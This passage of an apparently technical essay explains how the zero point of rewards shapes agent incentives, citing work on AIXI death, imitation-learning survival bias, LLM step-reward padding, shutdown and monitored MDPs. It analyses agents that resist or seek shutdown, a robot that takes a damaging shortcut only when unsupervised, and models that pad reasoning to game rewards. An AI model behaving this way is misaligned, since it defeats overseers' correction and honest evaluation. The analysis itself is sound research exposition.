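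We can restore the original preference by treating the end as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which has a reward at each step. The usual convention sets that reward to 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from that reward too, leaving is worth −10 and staying is again better by 5. Using zero after the end is therefore a value judgment, because it treats a step that never happens as being as good as a step with a reward of 0.

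Both kinds of reversal can occur in the cleaning robot's corridor, where the shift ends when the robot reaches either the crumbs (one step away, reward 0.5) or the pile of dirt (three steps away, reward 1). The table shows the returns after adding a constant to each step's reward, with γ = 0.9.

| Added to each step | Go to the crumbs | Go to the pile | Wander for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
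| −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −2.00 | Crumbs |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.00 | Pile |
| +0.2 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 2.00 | Wander |

A small penalty per step makes the robot settle for the crumbs, and a small bonus per step makes it avoid finishing at all. The designer may want the penalty, since time often matters, but should choose it deliberately.

The same problem affects reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress to speed up learning. In the standard method, the designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over n steps, the discounted additions sum to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged only if the task never ends or its final states have a potential of 0. Adding a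 constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state, including the last, has the potential −c/(1 − γ).

### Missing probability as death

AIXI, the idealised agent that weighs all computable environments, assigns a value to its own end, although its definition doesn't mention one. Its hypotheses are programs that predict its next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures. A semimeasure's probabilities for the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, whereas those of a probability measure add up to exactly 1. If a hypothesis gives the only two possible percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.1 is missing.

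Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. An agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again. They also define death as an absorbing state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, and prove that the two definitions are equivalent for a value-maximising agent if the reward in that state is 0.

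The proof moves the missing probability into the absorbing state. All other histories keep their probabilities and rewards. Each step in the absorbing state has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to a policy's value, whatever its probability and discount. Every policy therefore keeps its value, and AIXI behaves as if death had a reward of 0.

Two further theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and can choose an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids that action as long as another has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Death has a value of 0, which is the worst possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

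When death is only a risk, the size of the rewards matters as well as their sign. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment they call "perilous". Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so the weights add up to 1. Always choosing action 1 has the value

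1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

An agent that always chooses action 2 has a chance of 2^(−t) of surviving to receive the reward at step t, so the value is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The agent prefers the safe action. If we subtract 3 from each reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. The values become −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers action 2, which will probably kill it.

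The preference reverses because the reward after death has stayed at 0. Under the policy of always choosing action 2, steps while the agent is alive carry one third of the total weight on average, and steps after its death carry two thirds. If we also lower the reward after death to −3 per step, the value of this policy is −1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −7/3. Both policies are then worth 3 less than at the start, so the safe action is better again.

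The preference can reverse while both rewards are still positive. Subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, with values of 0.4 and about 0.47, so the agent prefers the dangerous action. Positive rewards give an agent a reason to stay alive, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. If action 2's original reward were 4, its value would be 4/3, and the agent would choose it despite the danger.

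AIXI does not know its environment, and surviving danger makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 10% chance of death at every step, and another makes the same predictions without the danger. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about 0.5% of what they were. Only death would be evidence for the danger, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 along the path it actually follows. An agent that has always stayed away from a cliff gains no such confidence about jumping, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts while it stays away. The implicit zero therefore loses its influence over dangers the agent keeps surviving, but not over dangers it avoids.

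*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses another definition of value that counts only the rewards in histories where the agent lives forever. In the perilous environment, an agent that always chooses action 2 is certain to die eventually, so this policy has a value of 0. After the shift, 0 is still better than −2, so this definition does not prevent the reversal.

### Missing probability as ignorance

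Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations.

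The agent still needs a single value for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected return under any measure in the set. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the result is the same as under the death interpretation. In the perilous environment, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 2/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3, so it is better than action 1.

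A third option is to ignore hypotheses that make no prediction and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table compares the options in the perilous environment.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, after subtracting 3 | Always 2, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with a fixed reward of 0 | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Death, with a reward that shifts too | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −2.33 |
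| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 1.33 | −2 | −1.67 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Shifting the rewards can reverse the preference only under the first treatment. Under the ignorance interpretation, the lowest possible reward shifts with the others. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 would no longer seek death, because it would treat the missing probability as the chance of receiving −1 for ever. But the result depends on which rewards count as possible. If the designer adds 0 to the possible rewards in the perilous environment, even though no action ever gives it, the value of always choosing action 2 falls back to 2/3.

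Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded way of rescaling instead. Their version of AIXI with a general utility function also allows a more direct solution. A designer who accepts the death interpretation can assign a utility to every history, whether it ends or not. The probabilities of all these histories add up to 1, so adding a constant to every utility does not change any preferences. The usual convention, which values a history that ends at the discounted rewards collected up to that point, is then one of many possible choices.

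That convention has a technical advantage when rewards are never negative and 0 is possible. If a program can approximate the environment's and the policy's probabilities from below, it can also approximate the policy's value from below. This generally fails when rewards can be negative. The Choquet integral keeps the property for a wider class of non-negative utility functions, but it cannot represent every way of assigning utilities to histories that end.

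### Survival and termination bias

The same unstated zero causes failures in practice. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without being told the expert's reward. One widely used method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it favours steps that look like the expert's. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Because the software implicitly gives a reward of 0 after the episode ends, the first formula also encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and the second encourages it to end the episode early.

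Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how this can make a bad imitation score better than the expert. The expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The learner goes to the second state, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's route. A perfect discriminator, which compares how often each step occurs in the expert's and the learner's behaviour, gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the positive formula and base-10 logarithms, the rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the learner's about 1.06, because the learner collects the first reward twice.

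One test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls over, replaced the discriminator with one that always gave D = 0.5. The reward was then the same positive number at every step and contained no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task can therefore come from the bonus for survival instead of from imitation.

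The same formula failed on tasks that reward speed. When Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 600 human demonstrations of how to reach or push a block, the agent did not learn the behaviour at all. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding an explicit absorbing state and letting the discriminator learn its reward from the demonstrations, as it does for any other state. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks.

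*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same pattern in episode lengths. With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit and the agents never learned the tasks. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a simple check for this bias. An agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always stops early, or never does, will fail one of them.

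The problem also arises when people write the reward by hand. Designers of simulated walking tasks often end an episode when the body falls, which saves time and speeds up learning. If the reward consists only of penalties, such as one for effort, the agent minimises its total penalty by falling at once. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that earlier work had not emphasised this danger enough. It recommends a bonus for each step the body stays up, or a penalty for ending the episode.

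A reward learned from human comparisons has no natural zero. When two stretches of behaviour are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals by the same amount, so any constant fits the comparisons equally well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable when tasks vary in length. Developers can avoid the problem by making all tasks equally long, or by adding an absorbing state with a reward of 0 and including the steps spent there in the comparisons. The second approach works because the comparisons then contain evidence about how taking another step compares with having finished.

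Language models that receive a reward for each step of their reasoning can show the same bias. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on mathematics with a reward for a correct answer plus a score for each step from a second model. The step scores were positive even for useless steps, so the model learned to write more of them. One solution had five real steps followed by a long series of useless ones, including an emoji and single words such as "ready" and "nothing", and earned a return of 146.42. The last steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, but stopping would have scored 0. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the data, whereas rewarding only correct answers raised it to 30.6%.

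One remedy moves the zero by subtracting a threshold from each score, then caps the result at 0, so most sound steps score 0 and weak ones score less. The other replaces each score with the difference between it and the next step's score. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are added, so extra steps no longer increase the total. Together, the two remedies gave an accuracy of 31.4%. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step was less reliable, because repeating a useless step still raised the total whenever that step scored more than the penalty.

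Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that summing step rewards in the ordinary way made training collapse within about 25 updates. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, which does not grow with the number of steps, and training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. An unsuitable baseline caused the opposite bias, towards fewer steps. It subtracted more from answers with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step. The number of steps can matter even when each step has no separate score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, rewarded the part of a wrong answer that came before its first error. The model began to split its reasoning into many small steps, so that more text came before the error. Leaving the last stretch before the error unrewarded greatly reduced the splitting.

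### Agents that can be shut down

The simplest model of shutdown is an absorbing state with a reward of 0. A reward maximiser whose rewards before shutdown are all positive gets less reward if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If those rewards are all negative, it has a reason to switch itself off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent with negative rewards as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

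Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using such an agent as a tripwire. It would act on its incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, ideally before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Nobody would have to define or detect a forbidden act. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction is a risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

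Designers usually want something between these extremes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, in which an agent must shut down when someone presses a button and must not try to prevent or cause a press. Moving the zero point cannot generally achieve this. Suppose an agent sometimes has work worth 0.5 per step and sometimes work worth 0.2 per step, each continuing forever unless someone shuts it down. With γ = 0.9, the two kinds of work are worth 5 and 2, so the agent resists shutdown during both. If the designer subtracts 0.35 from each reward, the totals become 1.5 and −1.5, so the agent resists shutdown during the first kind of work and seeks it during the second.

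To be indifferent to shutdown in both situations, the agent must receive a reward on shutdown equal to the value it would lose, which is 5 in one case and 2 in the other. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a proposal by Armstrong based on this idea, in which a correction to the reward makes an agent indifferent to shutdown. The correction must match the value of each situation, whereas a shift provides the same constant in all of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A negative value for continuing would provide that incentive, but only if the reward function correctly identified the catastrophe.

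*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a broader limit for problems in which an agent can switch itself off for a reward of 0 or tamper with its reward to receive a very high constant for ever, and in which some catastrophic states have positive rewards. No single reward function makes a reward-maximising agent meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every such problem. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

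These results apply to agents that choose actions to maximise future reward and know that shutdown ends it. If a language model learns to pad its answers because every extra step scored above 0, that is not evidence that it would resist being switched off. A reward of 0 after shutdown also does not remove every reason to resist. The cleaning robot's utility might instead depend only on whether the corridor is clean on Friday. Adding a constant to that utility changes nothing, and the robot still has a reason to avoid being switched off on Thursday if nobody else will clean the corridor.

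## Treating missing feedback as zero

The zero after an episode ends stands for steps that never happen, but a zero recorded for a step that did happen can mean four different things. The table gives an example of each for a household robot that also answers questions.

| Meaning of the 0 | Example | What the step was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Judged neutral | The robot crosses a clean floor | Nothing |
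| Not judged | The robot replies "I don't know" to a grader that only checks for the right answer | Usually more than a wrong answer and less than a right one |
| Judged but not shown | The robot spills water while its owner is out | Whatever the owner would have said |
| Never considered | The robot reaches a surface that nobody had in mind when writing the reward | Unknown |

A recorded 0 is accurate only when it marks a neutral step. The zeros in sparse rewards, such as those a chess program receives for every move before the end of the game, are accurate, though they slow learning because few steps carry any information. In the other three cases, the 0 replaces missing feedback, and collecting more data in the same way repeats the error.

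### Abstaining and guessing

Suppose a language model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above 0. Admitting ignorance and making a confident error both score 0 because the scheme has no separate value for abstaining, not because anyone judged them equally bad.

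A penalty of k for each wrong answer separates the two. The expected score for answering becomes

p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer sets k/(1 + k) = t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Threshold t | Penalty k | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
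|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The choice of penalty can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose two models each know 60 answers on a test of 100 four-option questions. One guesses the remaining 40 and gets ten right, while the other abstains. With no penalty, the guesser scores 70 and the other model 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the other model still scores 60.

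Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer, abstaining and a right answer score −k, 0 and 1, adding k to each score and dividing by 1 + k gives 0, t and 1, so abstaining scores 0.75 when t = 0.75. The shift doesn't change which reply is best, because every question is a one-step episode whatever the model replies. It also keeps the scores between 0 and 1, which matters if the training software clips rewards. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 would reduce a penalty of 3 to 1 and unintentionally lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5.

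The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so t should be higher for drug doses than for film trivia. The formula also assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose 0.6 per answer on average. A weak model that is right 30% of the time and can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones loses 1.8 per answer on average under the same penalty. It does best by always abstaining, and it then gets little practice at answering.

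### Judged but not shown

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves time worth 1 but does damage worth 10. A clock logs the time saved on every trip, but the damage goes into the log only when a supervisor is watching. The shortcut's true worth is 1 − 10 = −9. If the software treats a missing damage entry as 0, an unsupervised shortcut scores +1.

Occasional supervision may not correct this. If the supervisor watches a random 5% of trips, the average logged score is 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.5, so the shortcut still looks worthwhile. The average turns negative only if the supervisor watches more than 10% of trips. More trips at the same rate of supervision make the robot more certain that the shortcut is worthwhile, which is wrong. If the robot can tell when the supervisor is present, it learns from the log to avoid the shortcut on those trips and take it on all the others.

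The robot can avoid the mistake using only the log. It can average the damage over supervised trips alone, which gives 10 at any rate of supervision, and subtract that average from the time saved on every trip.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of such problems. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. When the reward is hidden, the agent receives the symbol ⊥, which is not a number. The monitor has its own states, such as a camera being on or off, and may have its own rewards, such as a negative reward for being watched. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including those it never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example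 of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer sees rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

Keeping the monitor separate from the environment changes what the robot learns. If a designer instead used an ordinary decision process, in which the owner comes home, finds a wet floor and gives a negative reward, the robot would learn that a spill is fine if it dries in time or if the owner never looks there.

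A small example from Parisi and colleagues has three places, A, B and C. Going from B to C and back brings rewards of +1 and −1, for a total of 0. Going from B to A and back brings −10 and +2, for a total of −8. The agent can ask to see the reward for any move without penalty. If it counts an unseen reward (⊥) as 0, it can make the trip to A seem to be worth 2 by asking only on the move worth +2. A monitor that clips the rewards it shows to the range from −1 to 1 causes a different error, making both trips seem to be worth 0.

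They then compared five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine cells. The goal gives a reward of 1, and each monitored step gives −0.2. In the simplest task, the agent can ask for monitoring at any step. A second task adds cells with a reward of −10. In a third, the agent must press a button in one cell to turn monitoring on or off. The table shows whether each version learned the best policy. Each result was the same in all 100 runs.

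| What the agent does with ⊥ | Simple | With penalties | With button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | No | No | No |
| Skips the update | No | No | No |
| Learns separate values for the two kinds of reward and maximises their sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learns separate values and puts the environment's first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fills in an estimate of the reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent that counted missing rewards (⊥) as 0 walked over the penalty cells unmonitored and accepted the negative reward for monitoring when it reached the goal. Replacing ⊥ with other fixed numbers also worked badly. The agent that skipped the update when the reward was missing learned only from monitored steps, so it stayed monitored all the time despite the negative reward. In the button task, it acted at random whenever the monitor was off because it had learned nothing in that state.

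The successful version keeps a running average of the rewards seen for each action in each cell, and uses that average whenever the reward shows as ⊥. The average does not depend on whether the monitor is on, so a penalty seen once while it is on also counts when it is off. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy in any finite problem where the agent can get from any situation to any other, every reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor shows either the true reward or ⊥. Learning still took up to twice as long as for an agent that saw every reward.

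An agent that can't always see its rewards has to seek out situations where it can, and a common method of exploration fails at this. Many algorithms start with optimistic estimates, so an untried action looks good until the agent sees a disappointing reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which lowers its total reward. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable and takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It doesn't see the coin's reward, so its estimate never falls and it keeps making the same choice. The paper's alternative occasionally sends the agent to whichever action it has tried least, including pressing the button, even though the agent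 knows that this lowers its reward.

### Rewards that nobody ever shows

If the supervisor never watches the shortcut, averaging can't help. Damage of 0 and damage of 10 produce the same log, but the agent should behave differently in each case. Such problems are called unsolvable, because no policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can see. In the extreme case, the agent never sees any reward, and every policy is best under some reward function.

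Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that is best if every reward that can never be seen is as low as possible. This is a new use for the bound on reward, because without a known minimum there would be no worst case to assume. If the worst possible damage is 10, the robot values the unwatched shortcut at −9 and avoids it, even if the shortcut is harmless. In one of their illustrations, an agent can go up to reach some gold bars, or left to an outcome it can never see, which is either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent goes up for the gold even if the treasure chest is on the left.

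Assuming the worst too early would stop the agent from finding out which rewards it can see. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent searches for unseen rewards and episodes in which it acts on what it has learned. The searches become rarer over time. One test grid had a treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose reward of −10 the agent could never see. Even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time, the agent learned to take the shortest safe route to the treasure. When it knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps. An earlier algorithm kept visiting the unseen cells because nothing corrected its random initial estimates of their value. If those estimates had started low, it would eventually have avoided the cells too.

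The new algorithm did better than the earlier one in 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about equally well in the other five. But the test with unseen cells favours pessimism, because the true reward in those cells was the worst possible. The same policy would have looked wasteful if those cells had contained treasure. Rare feedback also makes additional poor decisions unavoidable. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a bound on the number of poor decisions that grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, and they show that this dependence can hardly be improved.

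A less cautious approach is to assume that unseen places resemble seen ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of 1, watering a wet one −1, and spilling water on the floor −0.2. The grid has more than 10²¹ possible states, too many for the robot to keep a separate average for each, so it trains a neural network to predict rewards.

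When the robot could see its rewards for a penalty of 0.2 per step, the version with a reward network came close to the best possible policy and soon stopped requesting them. The version that counted ⊥ as 0 requested them constantly. Counting ⊥ as 0 can thus lead an agent to avoid observation when the hidden rewards are negative and to seek it when they are positive.

In a second test, the robot could observe rewards only in the left half of the room. This made the problem formally unsolvable, because the observed rewards could not rule out that watering plants on the right was bad. The robot still watered plants on the right almost as well, because its network treated similar plants alike and the designers had made the rewards the same on both sides.

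The next test put cacti in the right half, where watering one gave a reward of −1 that the robot could not see. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants, even though they looked different. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this kind of mistake by training 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks agreed on cases similar to their training examples but often disagreed on others. The robot repeatedly drew ten networks and improved its policy against the one, or the five, that predicted the lowest rewards.

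The visible half of the test room contained plants and cacti, and the other half also contained new kinds of plant. A robot with an ordinary reward network watered one new kind about four times per episode, apparently because that plant's code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The cautious robots watered it about 80% less, while watering ordinary plants at least 16% more. But nothing in the visible half shows whether the new plants need water, so the same caution could let one that does die.

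Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) starts from goals whose results the agent does not perceive. Its example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice will probably never see the result, but it is what she cares about.

An agent cannot learn some rewards of this kind. Two possible worlds may look the same to it while the rewards for its two actions, 1 and 0, are swapped between them, as with the robot that could not tell whether to shower or bake. If both worlds are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.9 and an initial reward of 0.5, the expected return is 5. An agent that knew which world it was in could earn 1 on every later step, for a return of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

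One alternative is to replace each missing reward with the agent's own expected reward, which is 0.5 at every step. Kosoy shows that this substitution never changes a policy's expected return, so it is a much better choice than 0. But it hides how much return the agent loses by not knowing which world it is in. With the substitute rewards, an agent that knew would also get a return of 5, so the calculated loss is 0 instead of 4.5.

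Kosoy's solution is to restrict what a reward can depend on. Two situations may have different rewards only if an agent could tell them apart, at least statistically, through some sequence of actions. A reward can therefore depend on whether people in Africa are alive, because someone can check, but not on whether a being exists if its existence makes no observable difference. Given this restriction and a continuity assumption, she proves that there is always an experiment whose result equals the reward on average.

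The experiment may use a lot of resources or be destructive. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows how many paperclips there are, but also sets off machinery that ruins them. The agent has to open the shutter sometimes to learn which levers work, then keep it closed and rely on what it has learned. Kosoy proves that if the environment has finitely many visible states and the experiments have a limited average length, an agent can do this with an average loss, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, that shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

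### Never considered by the designer

A monitor hides a judgment that somebody has made or would make, but a written reward function can also return a number for something its author never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. In one of the paper's tests, her reward is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She didn't think of lava, so she didn't specify a reward for it. If the software gives unlisted terrain a reward of 0, the robot will prefer lava to grass. If a classifier must label every cell as dirt, grass or target, lava will get one of those three rewards more or less arbitrarily.

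Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the goal, which the robot must interpret in light of the maps Alice was thinking of. The robot assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on those maps:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces on the training map)

Here the true return is measured by what Alice really wants, and β is how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 her choice carries no information, and a large β means she rarely makes mistakes. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wants from the reward she wrote.

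For example, suppose Alice could have written a reward that sends the robot around the lawn or one that sends it across. The route she really wants has a return of 1, the other has a return of 0, and β = 2. If she wants to protect the grass, she writes the reward that leads around the lawn with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. If she only wants speed, that probability is about 0.12. If she writes that reward, the odds that she cares about the grass therefore increase by a factor of about 7.4.

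The same calculation shows that Alice's silence about lava is no evidence of whether she would mind it. Neither route crosses lava, so the probability that she writes this reward is 0.88 either way, and the odds do not change. A 0 for something that does appear on the training map can be evidence. If the map had flower beds and Alice's 0 sent the robot straight through them, that would be good evidence that she does not mind. The method thus separates a deliberate zero from an accidental one by whether the number made a difference to anything the designer was considering.

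Tracking its uncertainty about the true reward helps the robot only if it plans cautiously. If crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its expected value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross it to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample several possible true rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them.

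This kind of planning depends on where zero is, even if every episode has the same length. The table shows two actions under two possible rewards, first with the original numbers and then with each reward shifted so that action 2 gets zero.

| Scoring | Action | Under reward A | Under reward B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Relative to action 2 | 1 | 8 | −1 | −1 |
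| Relative to action 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious choice changes from action 1 to action 2, although the difference between the actions is the same under each reward. The robot therefore needs a meaningful reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the robot's typical behaviour on the training map worked best. With that reference point, the robot does something like what Alice expected when it is uncertain.

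The tests used random maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that treated the written reward as evidence entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw sensor readings for each cell. In another test, the robot had two sets of sensors that gave matching readings for every kind of terrain on the training map, but lava registered as grass on one set and as the target on the other. A robot that took the reward literally could go to the lava, while one that treated it as evidence went to a target that registered as a target on both sets. All methods did worse when a classifier labelled the terrain before the robot saw it, because lava could then look exactly like the target.

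The method requires the robot to know a lot about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the robot knows which rewards the designer could have written and how an agent would behave under each. The rewards the robot considers possible must also include something close to the true one. If it considers only rewards that depend linearly on a cell's colour, it might have none that describes what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that her mistakes are random, whereas real designers may all tend to forget the same things.

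Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything new, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold. They expect the robot will do better to use its uncertainty to choose what to ask Alice. One answer about lava would give it the judgment that her reward left out.

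## How a reward misstates the goal it was written for

Alice's reward went wrong because she never thought of lava. A designer who thinks of everything that matters, and whose goal could be expressed as a single number, can still write down the wrong numbers. One common mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end.

### Means rewarded as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. The choice alone does not show whether the person likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them only for their health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

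The difference between ends and means corresponds to the difference between reward and value. Health has a reward of its own, while vegetables may only have value, because they lead to health. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward conflates the two if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, V is the value of a state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. A policy's score is its long-run average reward per step, so V is the total amount by which the rewards that follow a state are expected to exceed that average.

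Their example has three states and two actions.

| State | If the agent moves | If the agent stays | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains | −1 |
| Terminal goal | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state | M |

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, loses 1 at the instrumental goal and gains 20 at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, receiving −1 per step.

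If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6, because reaching it saves 100 steps of waiting, each worth 0.186 on average. The terminal goal has a value of about 19.8. The table shows the effect of mixing more of this value into the proxy reward, which is always 0 for the common state.

| β | Proxy reward, instrumental goal | Proxy reward, terminal goal | Proxy average, always moving | Proxy average, staying at the instrumental goal | True average of the policy that the proxy favours |
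|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 20.00 | 0.19 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 19.99 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −1.00 |
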